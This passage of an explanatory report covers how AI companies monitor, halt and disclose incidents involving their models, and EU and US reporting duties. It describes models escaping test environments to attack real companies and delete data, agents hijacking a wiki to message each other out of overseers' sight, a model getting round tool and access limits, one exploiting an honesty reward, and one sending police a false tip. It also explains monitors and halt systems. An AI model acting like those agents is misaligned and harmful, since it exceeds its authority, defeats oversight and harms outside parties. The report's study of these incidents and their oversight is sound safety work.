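The password case might cost only €50, much less than 300 overpayments, but it ranks higher because an agent that gets around one control may get around others. A score based only on money would not include that risk.

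Anthropic also assesses a model's behaviour separately from the damage it causes. Its model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic still rated its behaviour as less worrying than that of Mythos 5, although a scale based on damage alone might well have reversed the order. Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when researchers reran parts of the episode with signs that it had no authorisation. Mythos 5 usually continued until the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous.

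A severity score should come with a date for reconsidering it, because early scores can be wrong. On July 30 Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, after rerunning the episodes with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote.

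The owner of an alert should be one person who can act without asking permission, and preferably not someone whose project would suffer as a result. After the alert of June 27, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the hacking test. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The arithmetic predicts this weakness, since people who see mostly false alerts come to expect them.

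Employees also need a way to escalate concerns without going through the owner. Under a procedure OpenAI introduced in September, any employee may flag suspected model misbehaviour for review by the safety and alignment teams. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

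### Fixing, restricting, rolling back and pausing

The least disruptive response is to block a single action. After its July incidents, Anthropic deployed a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to detect unexpected internet access or attempts to escape from a test. The classifier stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The retailer's equivalent would be a payment system that refuses any refund above the purchase price.

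Restricting a system removes an ability across all its tasks, including harmless ones. For example, a retailer could let its agent propose refunds but not pay them. This limits the damage while engineers look for the cause, but creates more work for staff.

Rolling back means returning to an earlier version. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. Monitoring had shown that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. To roll back, a company needs a saved version from before the fault began and records that show when it began. The retailer can restore its own settings, but it can return to an older language model only if the developer still offers it.

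A pause is the most disruptive choice. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments, from broken tasks to ones that models could cheat on, and reinstated those only after repairing them. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

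Afterwards somebody has to check whether the action worked. Nelson and colleagues explain that the previous edition of NIST's guide, from 2012, treated incident response as a cycle. A separate team dealt with an incident, usually within a day or two, then held a review whose lessons fed into preparation for the next one. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the current edition recommends sharing many lessons as soon as responders identify them. An AI company has an extra reason to share lessons quickly, because thousands of copies of the same agent may be running during the review.

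### From the case to the board

Most cases reach a company's directors only through a risk register, if at all. The register lists each risk's estimated likelihood and impact, the person responsible, the planned response and its current state. The retailer's register might list "refund agent pays more than the goods cost", with the customer-service director as owner and a cap on refunds as the response.

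The company should use monitoring data to update the estimates in that entry, basing them on confirmed cases and the share of cases the checks catch rather than on the raw count of alerts. In the earlier example, the company receives 218 alerts a day after both checks and confirms 18 cases. The two checks together catch about 90% of serious cases, so the register should show about 20 a day. If the estimate has risen since the last quarter, the owner needs to find out whether the agent got worse or the detector improved.

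*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft revision of NIST's SP 800-221, explains how registers of computer-related risks feed into an enterprise risk profile, the overall picture of risk on which senior leaders base their decisions. Leaders can then weigh the refund agent against fraud, supply problems and exchange rates when deciding where to spend money. But the profile hides rare events that have cost little so far, such as an agent's first use of a stolen password. A board can address this by setting some limits in advance. For example, it could ask to be told whenever an agent uses credentials that nobody gave it, whatever the loss.

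Two broader documents cover AI specifically. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The "manage" function includes plans for monitoring after deployment and assigned responsibility for switching off a system that does not behave as intended. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how a company manages AI, including corrective action when something goes wrong and regular reviews by top management. Outside auditors can certify a company against it. A certificate is evidence that the company has a process for handling alerts, but it gives little information about how many serious cases the company's detector misses.

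Some AI developers have an additional route to the board. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for models with dangerous abilities, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ISO 42001 among its influences. This layered review suits decisions about releasing a model, which can take weeks, but responding to an overnight alert requires someone on duty who already has the authority to stop the model.

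### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page had a tip form, where the model wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

Anthropic detected Claude's false tip in late September and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the event. The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police still called the delay "unacceptable".

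The false tip was part of a wider disclosure on October 9. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company groups the behaviour into four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to escape the limits of a tool for fetching webpages

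The incomplete visa applications belong with the sensitive forms. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies and notified each agency.

One likely cause of the late detection is that Anthropic's monitoring was thinnest where these events happened. Anthropic said in August that it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally had automated reviewers look only at a sample of transcripts afterwards. A company that reviews 5% of its transcripts, for instance, has a 5% chance of seeing a single false tip.

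The other cause is the wording of the limits. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that they did not prohibit submitting forms. A monitor that only compared the model's actions with this list might have found nothing wrong. Even whether the tip was a control incident under the October guidance is debatable, because the agent did not clearly breach a limit anyone had set.

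Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. This fairly describes the damage, but the police were thinking of bereaved families and investigators' time, and a spam filter outside Anthropic's control had prevented any harm. A company that scores severity by itself, from its own records, can easily overlook what an event meant to the people affected.

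### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives these figures and reports that outside researchers discovered the takeover because none of the monitoring in place had caught it.

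OpenAI confirmed the takeover on September 5 and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had behaved in ways nobody intended. Reuters established that the company's leadership had known for weeks by then. OpenAI had treated the takeover internally as a research finding instead of a security incident, and later reported it to the European Commission.

The researchers' interest is understandable, since the agents had invented a way to communicate, they had stolen nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. But what happens next depends on whether the company labels the event a research finding or a security incident. Researchers normally study a finding until they understand it and publish when they are ready. For a security incident, the company assigns a severity level, an owner and a deadline, and somebody asks whether it must warn anyone. Here that question would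 have covered whoever ran the wiki.

The label can also keep a company from noticing that several events are related. On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more cases, summarised by Fried and Sabin. In one, models used an internal software server as a message board, much as the agents had used the wiki. In two others, models uploaded files to public hosting services. The earliest case dated from the previous October. If one team treats such events as research and another treats them as system faults, neither sees how often agents find new channels.

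OpenAI's September procedure places flagged cases on one of three tracks. The company promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation will take longer and have no fixed deadline. These will generally be complex cases that involve third parties, so outsiders may wait longest for the cases that affect them most, although OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating. Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards exists yet.

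### Searching old runs

Anthropic began looking through its own past tests in July because of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. It first used agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while preparing material for METR. They found a fourth incident in that set, which had happened in January.

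The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others that were similarly severe or worse.

People could not have done this alone, since reading 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take one person more than 400 years of full-time work. Using Claude to judge Claude has the same drawback as using GPT-5.6 Sol to study its own attack, because a model may share the blind spots of the one it reviews. The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but they were all break-ins during hacking tests, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour. A month later Anthropic disclosed the false tip and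 the visa forms. The company considers those cases much less severe, so they don't contradict the September result, but they illustrate how much a search depends on what people think to look for.

A company that searches its old records may also be legally required to report the incidents it finds, which gives it a reason not to look. Anthropic searched anyway and published the result, but a company with more to hide or more cautious lawyers might not.

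### OpenAI's halt system and release reviews

In November 2026 OpenAI described Control Room, a central system that tracks its research work with models and can stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports a maximum delay of 35 seconds between a decision to stop and the end of the model's output.

A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, raises an alert or pauses the job itself. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, the 35-second delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is working to shorten it.

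If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room works again. This fail-closed design delays research whenever there is a fault, but it prevents an agent from keeping itself running by disabling the system. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research work, while customer-facing services have separate emergency arrangements.

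Control Room makes the last step of the process very fast but does not speed up the earlier ones. In the Hugging Face case, 22 days passed between the first alert and the start of the shutdown, and hardly any of that time was spent waiting for a halt order to take effect. Automatic pauses could save much more time if the monitor detects the problem. A halt stops only the model's output, so a program an agent has already started on another machine could keep running.

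OpenAI published its wider safeguards on November 18, divided into research, internal use and external release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Earlier alerts can still affect these decisions, because a reviewer can ask what the monitors flagged during training and what was done about each flag, even if nobody thought any single flag justified a halt.

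OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that companies should have to produce similar structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration and acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in these industries.

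### Why companies are still unprepared

Both companies changed their procedures after embarrassing public incidents, and both had reasons not to do so earlier, most obviously competition. Every rollback or pause gives rivals time, and Anthropic warns of a race to the bottom unless companies and governments coordinate. It supports a verifiable slowdown across the industry, which would put companies at less of a disadvantage when they stop to investigate.

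Cost is another obstacle to monitoring, which adds about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs for the work it covers, according to eWeek. Staff are also scarce. In the spring Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Few deployers could do anything similar, and a retailer with one customer-service agent may have nobody whose job includes reading the agent's transcripts.

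When two organisations work together, it is often unclear who is responsible for an alert. An outside partner had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's break-ins, and Anthropic admits that third-party evaluations were the largest gap in its monitoring. It now asks partners to verify before each evaluation that the test environment is sealed, to state in every prompt what is off limits, and to have a monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model crosses those limits.

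Security experts quoted by Fried and Sabin say basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Chen accepts part of the criticism but says the models also improved faster than OpenAI had expected.

Even when people see an anomaly, they may have no plan for it, as NIST's 2025 workshops showed. A larger NIST workshop on May 14, 2026, with more than 400 participants, dealt with incident management. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises the resulting report, IR 8621, which came out in November. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, and it identifies gaps in preparedness and response. It reflects participants' views and does not measure how many companies are ready. Still, the workshop took place before the Hugging Face breach, and several of the gaps it identified turned out to matter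 that summer.

NIST plans to update its incident response guidelines, including SP 800-61, only a year and a half after the last revision, and to explore new resources to help model developers prepare. It also wants to work on monitoring and evidence collection. The existing guide was written for cybersecurity, where responders usually look for an attacker. When an AI system malfunctions, there may not be one, so NIST's *AI Incident Management*, the slides for the May workshop, proposes separate work on misuse and malfunction.

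The remaining task on NIST's list is to clarify what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. In the kettle case, the retailer will probably notice the wrong refund first, but only the developer can check whether the same model is making similar mistakes for other customers. Each may reasonably wait for the other unless they have agreed in advance who opens the case and who can order a halt.

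## Reporting duties in the European Union

Under the EU AI Act, nobody has to report the €400 refund to an authority. The Act requires only two groups of companies to report incidents. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, generally report to national authorities. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The duty for high-risk systems will probably affect far more companies eventually, but in December 2026 only the duty for general-purpose models has much practical effect.

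### High-risk systems

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 72, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider uses these data, which may come from deployers or other sources, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, for example on accuracy and human oversight. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. Where relevant, the provider also has to examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider sets this out in a post-market monitoring plan. The plan is part of the system's technical documentation, so the provider has to decide what to measure before selling the system.

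A provider of software that sorts job applications can learn almost nothing from one rejection, so its plan might include asking every employer for monthly figures on who applied and who passed. The provider could then see whether applicants from one district fail unusually often.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

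- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The harm has to have happened, so a near miss doesn't qualify. If the refund agent uses a manager's password to exceed its limit by €50, that is a control incident under the US guidance but not a serious incident under the Act.

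DLA Piper (2025) points out that many terms in this definition are vague or undefined. For example, the Act does not explain how large a loss must be to count as serious harm to property. The Commission has tried to narrow the part about fundamental rights in draft guidance. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), companies would have to report only infringements that interfere significantly with these rights on a large scale. The examples include discriminatory hiring software and credit scoring that excludes people whose names come from certain regions. A single unfair rejection would not be reportable under this reading. A provider could discover a reportable case only by comparing many decisions, which is a good reason to take the monitoring plan seriously.

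Article 73 requires the provider to report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where the incident occurred. It must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than a deadline of two, ten or fifteen days, depending on the harm. The deadline runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so an employer that is slow to pass on a complaint could use up the provider's time. If necessary, the provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

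The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that wants to retrain its model to see whether the fault disappears should therefore notify the authority first, and ideally keep a copy of the old version. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, and must immediately inform the Commission of the incident.

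The July amendment added an exception for companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. These companies report to the AI Office instead of a national authority, with some exclusions, such as critical infrastructure and most financial institutions. For example, an AI laboratory that sells a hiring tool built on its own model would report to the AI Office, while a start-up that builds a similar tool on the laboratory's model would report to a national authority.

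### General-purpose models with systemic risk

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The Act adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that they could cause harm on a large scale. Article 55(1)(c) requires these providers to track and document serious incidents. They must also report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate.

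The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. The Code is voluntary, the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Code's deadlines, set out in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, closely follow those in Article 73.

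| Harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, meaning a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
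| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The five-day deadline is the most relevant to the events of 2026. The Code sets this deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3(49) does not mention them, so the Act covers a breach only if it causes one of the listed harms. A company that signed the Code has agreed to report within five days, but it is doubtful that a voluntary code can widen the legal duty.

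After the first report, the company sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep the documentation for at least five years, while the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep their logs for only six months. A company therefore needs a way to exempt records from routine deletion as soon as it suspects that they belong to an incident.

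According to act legal, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The firm adds that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

### What applies in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act days before most of it was due to apply. The lawmakers explain that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and entered into force three days later.

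| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Reporting for general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Applies since August 2, 2025. Providers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2, 2027 |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | Possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Code of Practice deadlines | Voluntary, for companies that have signed |
| Report template for general-purpose models | Available since November 4, 2025 |
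| Monitoring and reporting for high-risk systems (Articles 72 and 73) | Little practical effect before December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Guidance and report template for Article 73 | Draft of September 26, 2025 |
| Template for the Article 72 monitoring plan | Due by September 2, 2027 |

The amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but not Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter and have formally applied since August 2, 2026. The postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so until those rules apply, the providers' duty covers hardly any systems.

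A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The lawmakers explain that selling one unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the reporting duty for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change. Many AI products will lose the exemption quickly because their providers change them so often.

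The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025. It published a draft almost two months late and asked for comments, especially on how the Article 73 duty fits with other reporting laws (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Commission does not appear to have published a final version. The draft does not cover general-purpose models, so it would not settle what counts as a serious incident for them.

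The Article 72 rules on monitoring plans have become less strict. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template instead, so each provider can adapt the plan to its own organisation. If the Commission publishes the guidance on the last permitted day, the first providers will have three months to use it.

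### Which parts of a report telemetry can fill

The template for general-purpose models dates from November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It follows the list of information in the Code, and act legal divides that list into nine items. A company can copy some items almost directly from its logs, while others require an investigation.

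| Item | What telemetry can supply | What people have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Times of the first and last relevant actions | Which action began the incident |
| 2. Harm and victims | Accounts, files and servers the agent reached | What the victims lost |
| 3. Chain of events | The order of model calls, tool calls and results | Steps on other companies' systems, and which step led to which |
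| 4. Model involved | The exact version that answered | Whether other models took part |
| 5. Available evidence | The logs and transcripts themselves | What is missing, and whether anyone could have altered the records |
| 6. Response | Times at which staff stopped jobs or withdrew credentials | What the company plans to do next, and why |
| 7. Recommendations to authorities | Very little | What the authorities could usefully do |
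| 8. Root cause | Inputs, outputs and safeguards that failed | Why the model produced those outputs |
| 9. Related patterns | Earlier alerts and near misses | Whether they are connected with this incident |

The first report covers items 1 to 7. The provider has to give only what it knows but must record what is missing, and the level of detail should match the severity of the incident. The root cause and related patterns can follow later, which is sensible because a company that had to explain the cause within days would often get it wrong.

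The Hugging Face breach illustrates the problem. Suppose OpenAI became aware of it on July 20, when the two companies found they were investigating the same event. The Code's five-day deadline would have been July 25. By then OpenAI could name the models and describe much of the break-in, but it needed Hugging Face's records to describe the harm. Even the start date was hard to establish, since the earliest traces dated from April and the break-in from July.

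Identifying the cause took even longer. Both companies thought that the agents were trying to get the test answers, and Wijk and colleagues corrected this only 37 days after July 20. An authority that read only the first report might have concluded that protecting the answers better would prevent a repeat.

Companies report near misses to the AI Office only under the ninth item, and only those they can reasonably connect with a serious incident. A company can find the relevant alerts months later only if it has kept them. The Commission warns that early signs are often scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so it expects companies to start collecting this information before anything goes wrong.

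Because a company may file several reports on one incident, act legal would have expected the template to have a clear field showing whether a report is the first, an update or the final one.

### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act if they take place before the provider places the model on the market or puts it into service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters, who works on digital policy at the think tank CEP, argues that this probably exempts the breach, because OpenAI was running an internal test on an unreleased model. He adds that Article 55 applies to providers of models that are on the market.

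The definition of a general-purpose model supports him because, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the agents, so on this reading the duty would never apply to that model, regardless of how much damage it did.

Herbosch and Bastians (2026) take the opposite view in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. They hold that the breach was reportable, partly by luck, but that future ones may not be. A few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, so the exemption for testing before release does not obviously cover them.

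If the agents on GPT-5.6 Sol contributed to the harm, the exemption is hard to defend on the grounds that the unreleased model carried out most of the activity and the test was part of its development, because the Act covers incidents to which a system leads "directly or indirectly". This argument against the exemption would not apply if another laboratory ran a similar test with only unreleased models.

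Another argument relies on the last sentence of Article 2(8), which excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. The agents attacked a real company, so the test arguably became a real-world test when they escaped. But OpenAI had planned a test in a sealed environment, and it seems strange to call an escape a form of testing. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the provision applies when a model breaks out of its test environment.

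The Act's introductory recitals also give some support to the case for reporting. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*, a provider should report if "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. This suggests that lawmakers did not want to limit the duty to products in customers' hands. However, recitals explain a law and can't override its articles, and "development" could also mean further work on a model that is already for sale.

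The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. The Act's definitions make this hard to accept when a company is only testing a model. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, which requires supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A company that tests a model on its own machines has not supplied it to anyone in the ordinary sense. The Commission's reading is more plausible for a model that staff use to run a service for European customers.

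Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach does not give enough legal certainty. If the exemption does cover agents that break out of a test, he wants the Act updated. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts acting in the real world. Uuk's argument is attractive, but it relies on the law's purpose, and a company facing a fine would reasonably ask where the text imposes the duty.

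Even without the exemption, somebody would have to show that the breach was a serious incident. The agents took private code and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, which closely fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear that this amounts to serious harm to property under Article 3(49). The released model is probably the firmest basis for a duty to report, but it is far from certain that such a duty exists.

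Küsters wants the Commission to use the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to clarify how companies should report serious incidents from tests before release. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in certified operations. Clarifying the rules would be a definite improvement, since the most demanding tests of dangerous abilities usually happen before release. But guidance alone may not be enough if a court finds that Article 2(8) excludes these tests.

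### What OpenAI filed

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18. The filing does not settle the legal dispute, because a company can report out of caution even if it doubts it has to.

It is uncertain whether OpenAI filed a report on the German wiki. TNW, citing Reuters, wrote in September that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed one but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. Both accounts seem to draw on the same Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one outlet may have misunderstood which incident the report concerned. Neither account is safe to rely on without the report or a clearer statement from the Commission.

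If a report exists, its date would matter because OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before confirming the takeover. But TNW points out that the Code has no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways without causing measurable harm. If agents took over a website without permission, that could be called a cybersecurity breach, but it is debatable whether the breach was serious, since the site was dormant and nothing was stolen.

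A third case suggests that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and said it could not confirm the attempted attack. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

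OpenAI's caution about what counts as a serious incident is defensible because the definition is vague, but it leaves the AI Office dependent on the company's judgement of its own incidents. After the wiki episode, OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing misaligned behaviour, according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS. This is true of behaviour that causes no harm, but a standard form for serious incidents had existed for ten months.

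### How the AI Office has used its powers

Before August 2026, the AI Office could deal with providers only informally. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. These include breaching the reporting duty, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model for evaluation and failing to take measures that the Commission has requested.

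The first formal requests for information went out on August 24. According to MLex, more than 30 companies worldwide received them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The unit responsible for these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web, so it can hardly investigate many companies in depth at once.

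In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, spoke publicly about requests for information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests because the AI Office considered the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. The questions concerned the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's break-ins at three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as an investigation, although Virkkunen mentioned only requests for information.

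These requests let the AI Office make progress without first resolving the dispute over Article 2(8). Both companies also have models on the market, and the Office can ask how they monitor those models regardless of a particular test's legal status. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government, is more skeptical and told MLex that the Office's powers ultimately amount to fines.

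A fine for failing to report also requires somebody to discover the incident. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, revealed both the wiki and the RubyGems case. The Office has since opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other providers' models. A deployer that finds something alarming in its own traces can use them even if the model's provider has noticed nothing.

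## Reporting duties in the United States

No general US federal statute requires companies to report AI incidents. Three states have passed reporting laws, but these apply only to companies that train the most powerful models. The retailer in the kettle case therefore has no duty to report under these laws, whatever its refund agent does.

California was first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It followed a stricter bill the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026. It aligns some key definitions with California's but sets a much shorter deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*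 (2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315.

### Who has to report, and how fast

All three laws apply to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need over three years to train one. The laws cover only developers that use that much computing power themselves, so a start-up that makes small adjustments to somebody else's model is not covered.

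A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, whether or not it sells the model. OpenAI's research model, which the company never intended to release, would therefore be covered if it was large enough. In the EU, lawyers disagree about whether companies must report incidents that occur in testing before release. The American laws largely avoid this problem, and their report forms include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

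Every frontier developer must report, but only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, face a penalty if they don't. Few companies with less revenue could afford to train a frontier model, but a well-funded start-up might.

The Illinois details below come from the bill as the state Senate passed it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
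| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
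| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| First annual summary of incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

The difference between California's 15-day deadline and the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois is larger than the numbers suggest, because the periods also start at different points. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 does not specify whether an incident counts as discovered while staff still disagree about what happened. In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the period. An automated alert with a one in twelve chance of being serious probably does not establish such a belief, but a reviewer's confirmation would, even if managers are still debating the cause. An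 alert that nobody has opened probably does not start the reporting period in any of the three states.

The penalties in all three states are small, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay at most 0.2% of that revenue for a first failure to report, and the largest laboratories would pay a far smaller share. By comparison, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

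### What a report contains

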